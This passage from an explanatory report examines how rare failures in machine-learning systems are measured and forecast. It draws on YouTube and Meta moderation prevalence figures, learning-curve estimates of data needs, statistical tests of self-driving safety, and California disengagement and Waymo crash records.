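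YouTube's sampling shows how to measure a rare failure well. Software scores each video for how likely it is to break the rules, sorts views into five groups by score, and samples the riskier groups more heavily. Reviewers judge thousands of sampled views a day, and the company weights the results by the true size of each group. In Barnett's illustration, with a true rate of 0.2% and 4,000 sampled views a day, the standard deviation of the daily estimate is 0.054 percentage points. Simple random sampling would give about 0.071, and would need about 70% more reviews to be as precise.

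These reviews also help the data engine by revealing banned videos that the detectors missed and no user reported. Google says it uses the reviews to improve its detection systems. A car company has no equally cheap way to find failures that don't show up in its recordings.

Changes in the rules can also move the rate. Google says the rate may rise after a new rule until the detectors adjust. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records a slight increase after the company tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025. A looser rule can have the opposite effect. In December 2024 YouTube began to allow videos "in the public interest" to stay up if as much as half of their content broke its rules, up from a quarter, according to Observador's *Youtube enfraquece moderação de conteúdos devido a "interesse público"* (2025). The rate can fall simply because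 YouTube judges fewer videos to be violations, according to Deccan Herald's *YouTube discloses percentage of views going to videos that break its rules*.

More recent counts of removals can't replace the violative view rate as a measure, because a higher count could come from more uploads, stricter rules or better detection. YouTube removed 11.15 million individual videos between April and June 2026, according to Business Standard's *India leads the world in YouTube video takedowns, ahead of the US*. It removed about 9.6 million in the first quarter of 2021, when the violative view rate was roughly twice its level at the end of 2024.

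### Meta before and after January 2025

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes a similar measure called prevalence, the share of content views that are of rule-breaking content. Kantor (2020), in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech*, gave Facebook's first figure for hate speech, about 0.10% in the third quarter of 2020. A year later, Facebook (2021) reported that hate speech prevalence had fallen by almost 50% in three quarters and credited a significant part of the drop to better AI systems.

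To allow more speech and make fewer wrongful removals, Meta stopped proactively removing some kinds of content in January 2025. In the steady-state model this lowers k, so prevalence should rise towards a new level. Meta saw no meaningful effect at first, according to its *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024*.

Violent and graphic content on Facebook then increased. The earliest figures come from Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, and the later ones come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) explains the rise in that quarter.

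| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce wrongful removals |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Better training and procedures for reviewers |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence roughly tripled in eighteen months, but it is unclear how much of that the new policy caused. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta attributed a further rise that quarter to its efforts to reduce mistakes, which had cut wrongful enforcement in the United States by more than 75%. The largest reported jump, however, may mostly reflect reviewers recognising more violations. Better labelling had already raised measured prevalence once, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter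 2024* (2024). Meta could settle this by having its retrained reviewers relabel a sample from 2024.

Other categories changed less. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, and rose again in the third quarter. Adult nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in mid-2026. Meta did not list hate speech among the exceptions to otherwise stable rates in its reports from mid-2025 to mid-2026, so by its own measure the hate speech rate has stayed about level.

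An outside count suggests the opposite. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit watchdog, analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress from the six months before and after the change. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports a steep rise in violent threats, and Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* puts the increase at fourfold.

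Both findings could be true. Suppose comments about politicians account for one in 1,000 views, and the share of those comments that are threats rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. Facebook's overall prevalence would rise by only 0.0003 percentage points, far too little to show up in its published ranges. An overall miss rate similarly hides how often a system misses people lying in the road.

Misses also trade off against false alarms. Suppose one post in 1,000 breaks the rules and the software catches every such post. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other posts, about half of its removals are mistakes. Meta says about 91% of removals on Facebook were correct in mid-2026. To match that here, the software could wrongly flag only about one acceptable post in 10,000. A company can always report fewer misses by accepting more wrongful removals, so prevalence figures should be reported with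 false-positive figures.

The accounting firm EY examined Meta's numbers for the last quarter of 2021. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes EY's opinion that the numbers were fairly stated under the specified criteria. Such an audit can confirm that a company followed its own method, but not that its definition of hate speech is sensible.

### Removing a billion accounts

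Fake accounts fit the steady-state model best, because the people who run them can replace the ones they lose. According to Social Media Today, Meta long estimated that fakes made up about 5% of Facebook's users, then lowered the figure to 4% in 2025. Meta (2026) reports acting against 692 million fake accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth, an increase of more than half. Its estimate of the fake share of daily users still rose from about 4% to about 5% between those quarters.

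Meta writes in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) that disruption "displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". It gives the example of Southeast Asia's scam compounds, where sustained enforcement has coincided with signs that operations are moving to other countries. Meta took down 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in 2025. Like the billion fake accounts, this figure measures how much work the company did, and a high number could equally mean there were more scammers.

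### Generated text since 2023

Language models make it easy to write a thousand different versions of the same message, which should raise u. Meta's reports describe a Russian network that used AI-generated content to pose as grassroots African news, and a Pakistani one that used AI to choose targets, write in several languages and make realistic videos. Meta caught both networks, so its reports are evidence that attackers use these tools, but not that generated messages get past filters more often than human-written ones.

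The platforms' overall rates are only weak evidence. YouTube's violative view rate was 0.08–0.10% at the start of 2023 and 0.08–0.09% at the end of 2024, a period in which text and image generators became widely available. If generated content helped rule-breakers on YouTube, better detection roughly made up for it. This doesn't apply to spam, which the rate excludes and where easily generated text should help most.

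Defenders have published more measurements, mostly of their own products. Meta credits language models with a fall of about 29% in adult nudity on Facebook in 2026. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* says that new AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and cut user reports of high-profile impersonation by 80%. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Meta also uses language models to take posts that clearly break no rule out of the review queue, which leaves reviewers more time for doubtful ones.

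These gains may shrink as opponents adapt to the new models, and a defender's results look best in the first months after a change. Meta has also begun to use AI to help measure prevalence. If the models that measure violations miss the same ones as the models that remove them, a new evasion could spread while the published rate stays flat. Waymo's Critic and driving software could have the same weakness if they share a model.

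### Which lessons apply to cars

A spammer who finds one spelling that gets through will send it a million times. A failure that was rare in last month's mail then becomes common in today's, so the filter's low average error gives little protection. But the volume also makes the failure easy to discover, because thousands of users report it within hours. By contrast, a person under a tarpaulin remains a rare sight for a self-driving car, however badly the car handles it, so the company may wait years to learn of the problem.

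Fixes also last longer when no opponent is adapting to them. Pictures of people on the ground will still be useful for training a car in ten years, but examples of last year's spam tricks lose much of their value once senders abandon those tricks. A flat spam rate is therefore poor evidence that a car's failure rate will flatten. If it does flatten, engineers should first look for wrong labels, missing sensors or a long tail of rare cases.

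The steady-state equation can still apply to cars, because new failures can arise without opponents. Cities change their road layouts, and companies expand into places with different weather. Software updates also add failures, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with school buses. If releases add failures at a steady rate and engineers repair a fixed fraction of the known faults each month, the failure rate settles at u/k, as it does for spam. The company can then lower that rate by testing updates more thoroughly or repairing faults faster, without collecting more data.

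YouTube's random audits are harder to copy when failures are much rarer. At a failure rate of 0.1%, reviewing 4,000 clips a day finds about four failures a day, even with simple random sampling. At one failure per million clips, the same number of daily reviews would find about one every eight months.

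## Estimating how much more data a target error rate needs

A company needs to know how much data the next improvement will take before it pays for another year of driving and labelling. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) estimate in *How Much More Data Do I Need?* that outlining the cars in 100,000 driving images would take 170 to 460 days of nonstop work.

Engineers can estimate how much more data they need from the data they already have. They train the model on larger and larger subsets and measure each version's error on the same test set. They then fit a learning curve to the results, extend it to the target error and add a safety margin. After collecting the new data, they retrain the model and refit the curve with the new result. *The Shape of Learning Curves* recommends leaving some measurements out of the fit to check whether the curve predicts them.

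### Two measurements, five answers

Suppose a detector's error is 4% with 100,000 training examples and 3% with 200,000, and the target is 1%. For a power law without a floor, the learning exponent is

a = ln(4/3) / ln 2 = 0.415.

The error still has to fall by a factor of three, so the data must grow by a factor of 3^(1/0.415), or about 14, to 2.8 million examples.

If the error rate has a floor of 0.5%, the part above the floor fell from 3.5% to 2.5%, which gives a = 0.485. That part now has to fall fivefold, to 0.5%, which takes 5.5 million examples. If the floor is 1%, no amount of data is enough. Other kinds of curve also fit both points exactly.

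| Curve | Error at 400,000 examples | Examples needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, no floor | 1.69% | 580,000 |
| Logarithmic | 2.00% | 800,000 |
| Power law, no floor | 2.25% | 2.8 million |
| Power law, floor of 0.5% | 2.29% | 5.5 million |
| Power law, floor of 1% | 2.33% | Never enough |

A third measurement, at 400,000 examples, would probably rule out the exponential curve. It would hardly help distinguish between the three power laws, which differ by less than 0.1 percentage points at that size. On a test set of 10,000 images, chance typically moves the measured error by 0.15 points. Even if the first two measurements were exact, engineers would need about 130,000 test images to tell an error floor of 1% from no floor.

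The first two measurements are also uncertain. The power law without a floor gives an estimate of 1.5 million examples if the true error at 200,000 examples is 2.8% instead of 3%, and 7.4 million if it is 3.2%. Aiming for 0.8% instead of 1%, to leave a safety margin, raises the estimate from 2.8 million to 4.8 million.

### How far the estimates miss

Mahmood and colleagues, at NVIDIA, tested the procedure on datasets whose full learning curves they had already measured. They usually started with a tenth of the data, fitted four kinds of curve, and checked how much data each predicted they would need.

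Small errors in predicted accuracy led to large errors in the estimated amount of data needed. An ImageNet classifier needed about 900,000 images to reach 67% accuracy. Curves fitted to results from up to 600,000 images were off by 1 to 6 percentage points in predicting accuracy at 900,000 images, and by 120,000 to 310,000 images in estimating how many were needed to reach 67%.

The curve that predicted accuracy best could also give the worst estimate of how much data was needed. With a tenth of ImageNet, the arctangent curve's accuracy predictions were typically off by 3 points, compared with 24 for the power law. But the arctangent curve levels off early, so its estimate was about 4.5 million pictures, five times too many. The power law usually underestimated the number needed.

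The team corrects for this by aiming for a higher score than the real target. They set the margin on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs, by raising it until the procedure collected enough data for every target, and then used the same margin on other datasets. For the power law, the table shows the amount of data collected divided by the amount needed. Each figure is the lowest over all the targets tried, so a figure below 1 means the procedure missed at least one target.

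| Dataset | One round | Five rounds | One round, corrected | Five rounds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.43 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| BDD100K (street scenes) | 0.49 | 0.94 | 2.45 | 1.48 |
| nuScenes (overhead maps) | 0.58 | 0.94 | 24.58 | 1.07 |

Both the margin and the extra rounds were needed. Five rounds without the margin still yielded too little data, and the margin with only one round could overestimate the amount needed by a factor of about 25. With both, using the three curves that tend to underestimate the amount led to collecting between 1.03 and 2.5 times the minimum.

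These were simulations with a fixed model and randomly chosen data, and they extended each curve by at most a factor of ten. The worked example has to extend its curve by a factor of at least 14.

### Paying for too much or too little

Collecting too much data wastes money, but collecting too little can delay a product or sink it. *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues, 2022) puts both costs into one formula. Let q₀ be the number of examples a company has, q the number it will have after collecting more, c the cost of each new example and P the loss if it misses the target. With one round of collection left, the company should choose q to minimise

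c(q − q₀) + P × (chance that q is too small).

If an image costs $1 and failure costs $1 million, another 10,000 images are worth buying only if they raise the chance of success by more than one percentage point. In the worked example, going from 2.8 million to 5.5 million images pays off only if the floor is 0.5%. If engineers think there is a 30% chance of that, the extra 2.7 million images are worth buying only if failure would cost more than about $9 million.

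The method estimates these chances by refitting the learning curve to many random resamples of the measurements. Each refit gives a different data requirement, and the spread shows how uncertain the estimate is. On BDD100K, a plain power law missed the target in 77% of runs with one round of collection and 23% with five. The new method missed it in 12% of runs with one round and 0% with five. Its successful runs spent on average three times the minimum with one round and 1.35 times with five.

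It did worse when some classes cost more to collect than others, as rare classes do. With one round, it missed the target in 33% to 54% of runs on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. In one set-up, the runs that met the target cost over 40 times the minimum, even after the researchers removed the most extreme cases.

Later work mostly tries to forecast from smaller samples. *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2023) starts with as few as five images per class. Error falls slowly at first, so a power law fitted to so little data greatly overestimates how much more is needed. The paper instead fits a curve that bends and then becomes straight on logarithmic axes, and uses curves from other datasets to predict where the bend ends. It also limits each round of collection to the range where the forecast is fairly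 certain. Together, these changes cut overestimates by 76% for classifiers and 91% for detectors.

*In-context learning predicts clinical endpoints from bulk transcriptomes across diseases and platforms* (2026) also found that learning curves from other datasets improved forecasts. It used pilot studies of 30 people to forecast how well a model would rank patients in the full study, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Extending the pilot's own learning curve gave an average error of 0.260, hardly better than the 0.274 from assuming no improvement. A method that had learned typical curves from earlier studies reduced the error to 0.180.

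### Why the curve may not continue

Some learning curves change slope. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, describe such curves with a formula that joins several power laws. With one break, it can be written as

error = floor + c n^(−a₁) × [1 + (n/B)^(1/w)]^(−w(a₂ − a₁)).

The exponent is a₁ when n is far below the break at B and a₂ when n is far above it, and w sets how gradual the change is. This family of curves gave the best extrapolations on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks in the comparison.

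But the formula needs data from beyond the break. When a network learned to add four-digit numbers, its error began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples. Caballero and colleagues could predict the rest of the curve only after including results from at least 720 examples.

A break can also make progress slower than forecast. For DriveGPT, a power law through the collision rates at 2.2 million and 21 million segments of driving would have predicted an 80% reduction with about 35 million segments, but that reduction took 120 million.

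More data can make a model worse. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured learning curves for many methods on tabular data. About 14% of the curves either rose somewhere or failed to show steadily diminishing returns, and 7% ended with a higher error than they had reached earlier. The squared error of a fitted power law was typically more than ten times as large on curves that rose somewhere as on the others. The problem affected 28% of the curves for simple neural networks but only 3% for random forests, which combine many decision trees. Rescaling the inputs in a standard way fixed most of the neural networks' curves, so these results are weaker evidence about carefully tuned image models.

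Rare classes make the estimate harder because each class has its own learning curve. The overall error is a sum of these curves, and it flattens as the slowest ones come to dominate. When Mahmood and colleagues fitted curves to single classes in nuScenes, the forecasts were too optimistic for most classes. Detection of bicycles, trucks and construction vehicles, the three classes with the lowest scores, sometimes got slightly worse with more data.

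People lying in the road are far rarer than any of these. If one example in 10,000 shows such a person, the training subsets of 100,000 and 200,000 examples contain about 10 and 20 of them, and a test set of 10,000 contains about one. Engineers can't fit a curve to so few examples, so they first have to collect a separate test set of people lying in the road.

### Data to improve and data to prove

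Even if the forecast is right and the system reaches its target, the company still has to show that it has. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, or nearly e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. So if no failures occur in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about

3/n.

The limit rises to 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 10.5/n after five.

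As the target error rate falls, the training data needed to reach it grows faster than the testing needed to prove it. With the worked example's exponent of 0.415 and no error floor, cutting the error rate tenfold takes about 260 times as much training data but only ten times as much failure-free testing. However, engineers can choose, generate and reuse training data, whereas the rule requires fresh trials that represent real use.

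*Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the rates they used for human drivers. The last column follows from the 3/n rule.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million |
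| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million |

In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) says that 100 cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to cover the miles needed to assess their death rate, while 10,000 cars would take six weeks. Waymo's driverless cars have already covered most of that distance.

Showing a modest improvement takes much more driving. If a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human rate, it must drive about 5 billion miles to have even a 50% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that it is safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish safety with respect to deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

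A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. A car with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of passing. Allowing five failures requires 3.5 times as many miles but raises that chance to 57%. In *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023) weigh the manufacturer's risk of having a reliable car rejected against the risk of passing an unreliable one and the length of the test.

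Targets for less severe outcomes require far fewer miles. Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, set targets for San Francisco from the records of two fleets of human ride-hail drivers on the same kinds of road. Those drivers had one crash per 15,414 miles. Jäger and colleagues doubled that distance because they assumed each driver was mainly to blame for half of their crashes, and the 3/n rule then gave a target of 92,355 crash-free miles. Using only one of the fleets, which had not recorded every crash, raised the target to 165,646 miles. For crashes with a meaningful risk of injury, the target was about 510,000 miles.

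By February 2024, Waymo had reported 1.24 million driverless miles in the city. Jäger and colleagues judged from their own reading of brief crash reports that its cars had caused at most two crashes with a risk of injury. That count gives 97.6% confidence that the cars met the human standard.

### When the software changes

All these calculations treat the miles as tests of one unchanging system. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that any software update, or changes in the places where the cars drive, could invalidate earlier experience. He adds that human crash rates vary widely with conditions, so companies can pick a flattering comparison.

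Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in autumn 2025, and gets new software every month. Each version drives about 9 million miles. If nobody dies in that distance, the upper limit on the death rate is still 33 per 100 million miles, about 30 times the rate for human drivers.

Throwing away all the old miles is too strict, because most of a car's behaviour usually stays the same after an update. But if each release reduces the weight of all earlier miles by even 10%, the weighted total can never exceed ten releases' driving, or 90 million miles. The upper limit on the death rate then stays above three times the human rate, however many years the fleet drives without a death, unless the fleet grows or updates become less frequent.

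### Getting more evidence from each test

Kalra and Paddock suggest supplementing road tests with accelerated testing, simulators and pilot studies, according to GlobalSpec. Importance sampling is a way to accelerate tests in simulation. The simulator generates dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road, and engineers then correct for the exaggeration:

failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ p(x_i)/q(x_i), summed over the runs that fail.

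p(x_i) is how often situation x_i occurs on the road, and q(x_i) is how often the simulator generates it. If the simulator generates a situation a thousand times more often than it occurs on the road, each failure in that situation counts as a thousandth of a failure.

A made-up case with a known answer shows how many simulated drives this can save. Suppose the hardest braking by the car ahead on each drive follows a bell curve, and the car under test crashes only if that braking is more than 4.75 standard deviations above average. This happens about once in a million drives. Ordinary simulation needs about 100 million drives to estimate the crash rate with a standard error of 10%. If the simulator instead centres the bell curve on the crash threshold, about half the drives end in a crash, and about 540 drives give the same standard error.

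The saving depends on knowing which situations are dangerous. If the car also crashes when a person is lying in the road and the car ahead brakes gently, a simulator that concentrates on hard braking will rarely generate that crash. The correction also requires the true road frequencies p(x_i), which must come from real driving.

Extreme-value extrapolation uses recorded near misses instead. Engineers measure how often events exceed a high threshold, fit a curve to the excesses, and extend it to the point where a crash would happen. In the bell-curve example, braking exceeds two standard deviations in 2.3% of drives and three in 0.135%, which is 17 times less often. Extending that rate of decline to the crash point at 4.75 standard deviations gives about 9.5 crashes per million drives. That is almost ten times the right answer, because on a bell curve each additional standard deviation reduces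 the frequency by a larger factor than the one before.

Extreme-value theory therefore lets the pace change. For many kinds of data, the chance that an event above the threshold exceeds it by more than y is approximately

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential.

The forecast is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose that in a million miles a car passes within 2 metres of a pedestrian 1,000 times and within 1.5 metres 100 times. The forecast depends on how many of those passes were closer than 1 metre.

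| Passes closer than 1 metre | ξ | Forecast miles per collision |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.1 | 1.2 million |
| 10 | 0 | 10 million |
| 5 | −0.1 | 33 billion |

If ten close passes are expected, the actual count could easily be five or fifteen by chance, so a million miles would provide very little information about the collision rate in this case.

The method also assumes that collisions are more extreme versions of near misses. This is reasonable for a car that detects pedestrians but sometimes leaves them too little room. But a car that doesn't detect a person under a tarpaulin may drive straight into them, with no earlier near misses to warn engineers.

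## What self-driving fleets show about reliability over time

Engineers can compare forecasts of falling failure rates with the records of self-driving fleets. The longest public record is of disengagements for cars with a test driver on board, and of crashes for cars without a driver.

### California's disengagement reports

Since 2014, California has let companies test self-driving cars on public roads with a person in the driver's seat who can take over. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* that companies must report once a year the date, place and cause of each disengagement, as well as every car's monthly mileage. Before December 2017, companies reported only monthly totals.

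A company has to report a takeover if the technology failed or if the driver needed to take control to stay safe, and the company itself decides which takeovers meet that test. Zhao and colleagues warn that as the software improves, test drivers may come to trust it and become worse at taking over when they should. Pan and colleagues point out that dangerous driving also isn't counted if nobody takes over.

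The reports leave out the car's speed, the type of road and the software version. Suppose a car disengages 0.02 times per 1,000 miles in the suburbs and 0.2 times downtown. If the company moves from 80% suburban driving to 80% downtown driving, the overall rate nearly triples, from 0.056 to 0.164, even though the software hasn't changed.

### Growth curves fitted to the test records

Zhao and colleagues applied eight software reliability growth models, including Duane's power law, to 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months. They had only monthly totals, so they placed each month's disengagements at random points in that month's mileage. After every disengagement, each model used the earlier data to predict the median distance to the next one.

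A good model's median forecast should be too long about half the time and too short the other half. Most of the models failed this kind of test because they were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. The team then recalibrated the models by correcting each new forecast for the bias in earlier ones. After that, most of the forecasts had a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. If disengagements happen at a steady rate, that means an average of about one per 11,000 miles.

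Zhao and colleagues recommend such models for planning tests, but not for showing that a car is safe. A bad update could raise the failure rate sharply, and the forecast would not change until the next failure.

Two other teams analysed the same 479 disengagements, which four companies reported between December 2017 and November 2019. Hong and colleagues fitted three standard growth curves and a flexible one. Pan and colleagues used a simpler model in which the disengagement rate per mile changes by the same percentage every month. The last two columns of the table extend their monthly estimates over the full two years.

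| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change over two years | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −40% | −72% to +28% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −82% | −90% to −69% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −97% | −99.6% to −78% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +21% | −59% to +260% |

Cruise has the clearest improvement, roughly 80% in both analyses. Pony AI's improvement looks larger but is based on very little driving. All its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove about ten miles a day.

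The two teams disagree about Waymo. Hong and colleagues concluded that its rate fell from near 0.1 per 1,000 miles to about 0.05. Pan and colleagues found no trend they could distinguish from zero, after widening their error margins because Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the parameters that Hong and colleagues report describe a rate that rose from about 0.08 to 0.09 over the first eight months and then fell to 0.06. That pattern would be hard to detect with a model that assumes one steady monthly change.

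These fits are also unreliable for forecasting. The standard curve that best fitted the Waymo and Cruise data assumes that a car driving a steady mileage will have only a limited number of disengagements, so its disengagement rate must eventually reach zero. The flexible curve fitted the Waymo and Pony AI data clearly better than any standard curve, which suggests the two companies' progress was uneven.

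Jäger and colleagues sorted Waymo's disengagements by cause, for test cars that started work between April 2019 and November 2022. Among cars that started between December 2020 and November 2021, the rate of disengagements that Waymo blamed on software rose at first and then fell significantly after about six months. A power law can't rise and then fall, and it fitted these data too poorly to use for forecasting.

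Disengagements blamed on perception, such as a camera or radar failing to detect an object accurately, did not become less frequent. After about 100 days they settled at roughly one per car every four years, and the rate per mile rose for cars that had driven more than 18,000 miles.

The evidence that Waymo could fix its software but not its perception is weak. The researchers measured time from the day each car started work, but a software update can reach old and new cars at the same time. Cars that started between February and November 2022 had no perception disengagements, which could reflect improvement or just less driving. The software category also appears in the records only from January 2021 to April 2022, so Waymo may have changed how it labelled causes.

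### A forecast of fifty years

Perrone also uses an assumed growth curve to estimate how long testing would take. The paper, dated 31 December 2024, uses the Crow-AMSAA formula with an initial rate of 0.0001 fatal crashes per mile, a growth rate g of 0.4 and a target of one death per 100 million miles. Assuming two deaths per fatal crash, robotaxis would need about 51 billion miles to reach the target. At an assumed billion miles of testing a year, real and simulated combined, that would take about 50 years, excluding manufacturing and approval.

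A growth rate of 0.4 is reasonable for hardware, but with everything else the same, changing g to 0.5 cuts the 50 years to about four months, and changing it to 0.3 raises them to 195,000 years. Raising the assumed number of deaths per crash from one to five, as Perrone does for lorries, multiplies the miles needed by 56.

Waymo's record gives a rough check on the starting rate. With the robotaxi settings, the formula implies nearly 40 deaths in the first 271 million miles. Waymo's cars had driven that far without a driver by June 2026, and its published figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, whoever was at fault. Counting simulated miles doesn't fix the forecast. Waymo reports tens of billions of them, about as many as the formula requires in total, so its cars should already be close to the target. Perrone acknowledges that a company has to calibrate the constants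 on its own data, and without that step the formula can't give a useful date.

### Waymo's crashes without a driver

Waymo's online Safety Impact hub covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. It gives a rate of 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was also 82% lower for crashes in which any airbag deployed, and 95% lower for crashes with a serious injury or a death. Its cars were in seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected at the human rate.

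Waymo compares its own crashes, taken from the reports that federal rules require, with human drivers' crashes in police records for the same counties, excluding freeways. It weights the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police.

The totals on Waymo's hub combine all software and hardware versions since driverless service began, so they are slow to reflect recent changes. The injury rate was 0.71 through both December 2025 and March 2026, and 0.67 through June. Subtracting the December totals from the June totals isolates the first half of 2026. The table shows the resulting rates, in crashes per million miles, for the four cities in both releases.

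| Outcome | Waymo, to end of 2025 | Humans | Waymo, first half of 2026 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.71 | 3.9 | 0.59 | 3.3 |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.28 | 1.6 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.20 |

Waymo's injury rate fell by 18%, but the human benchmark also fell, by 16%. The benchmark fell mainly because of San Francisco, where it dropped from 7.5 injury crashes per million miles up to the end of 2025 to about 5.3 for the new miles. Waymo's cars had probably spread to streets where people crash less often, though an update to the human data could have the same effect. In both periods, Waymo's injury rate was about 82% lower than that of human drivers on the same roads. Its rate of airbag crashes rose slightly, but there were only 30 in 92 million miles, so the change could easily be chance.

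The fleets had more injury crashes than a growth curve would have predicted. The total in the four cities was 122 by the end of 2025 and 176 by June. If the rate had been falling with g = 0.4 since the first driverless mile, the June total would have been about 158. With no improvement, it would have been 188, or about 177 after allowing for the safer streets. The best estimate of g, allowing for the streets, is therefore close to zero, with a 95% range from roughly −0.3 to 0.3.

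Six months is a short period, and most of the improvement may have come earlier, when Waymo tested with drivers on board. Earlier crash data are too sparse to show whether it did. *Comparison of Waymo rider only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles through October 2023. That rate came from three crashes in 7.14 million miles, so the true rate could have been anywhere from 0.09 to 1.2.

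Changes in method make a longer series harder to build. One example on the hub uses 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. Combining it with the later totals would imply that the rate fell from 0.48 to 0.14 crashes per million miles and then more than doubled. A change in which crashes are counted is a more likely explanation, and Waymo (2025) publishes release notes about such changes.

In a June 2026 post, Waymo describes its safety performance as still strong. That description is fair because the crash rate stayed far below the human rate while the fleet added 100 million miles in six months. But a steady crash rate is little evidence that each additional mile makes the cars safer.

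### Crashes that no training data can prevent

A flat crash rate doesn't prove that the software has stopped improving, because the hub counts every crash, regardless of who caused it. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of about 183, were rear-end collisions. A car that stops at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind. Jäger and colleagues read the reports of 21 crashes in San Francisco and judged Waymo to be at fault in five.

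*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, Understanding AI's review of individual crash reports, includes several crashes where fault is hard to assign. In one, a teenager opened the door of a Waymo travelling at 35 mph and got out. The car braked hard but ran over the teenager's foot.

If other people cause 80% of the crashes and Waymo halves the rest, the total falls by only 10%. Their mistakes set a floor on the crash rate, much as wrong labels set a floor on measured test error. Counting only the crashes Waymo caused would remove this floor, but it would require judging fault in every case and, at the 2026 rate, would leave only about a dozen injury crashes per 100 million miles.

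### Objections to the human comparison

The comparison with human drivers has weaknesses, though none looks large enough to reverse the result. Without the correction for unreported human crashes, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The human figures also include older cars with fewer safety features, but an insurance study described on the hub suggests this matters little. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models.

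The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found a smaller advantage for a broader group of crashes. It reports in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% below the human rate over about 50 million driverless miles.

The hub counts only crashes, which is its biggest gap for a study of rare failures. Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus violations it linked to its 2025 recall or in the freeway construction-zone incidents of November 2026. The hub's figures could stay the same whether or not a data engine fixed these problems.

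### Tesla's supervised driving

Tesla's figures are even harder to interpret. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system steers and brakes, but a driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary, so the crash rate measures the software and the driver together. If the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and drivers catch 999 out of 1,000, the cars crash once in a million miles. If an update halved the software's mistakes but drivers relaxed and missed two in 1,000, the crash rate would stay the same.

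Drivers also choose when to use the system. If they turn it on mainly on motorways, or turn it off in heavy rain, a comparison with all human driving favours the software. *Robotaxi safety crash data 2026* (2026), a post on the anonymous blog safe-self-drive.pages.dev, points out that Tesla uses its own method for counting these collisions, so its rates can't be compared with Waymo's.

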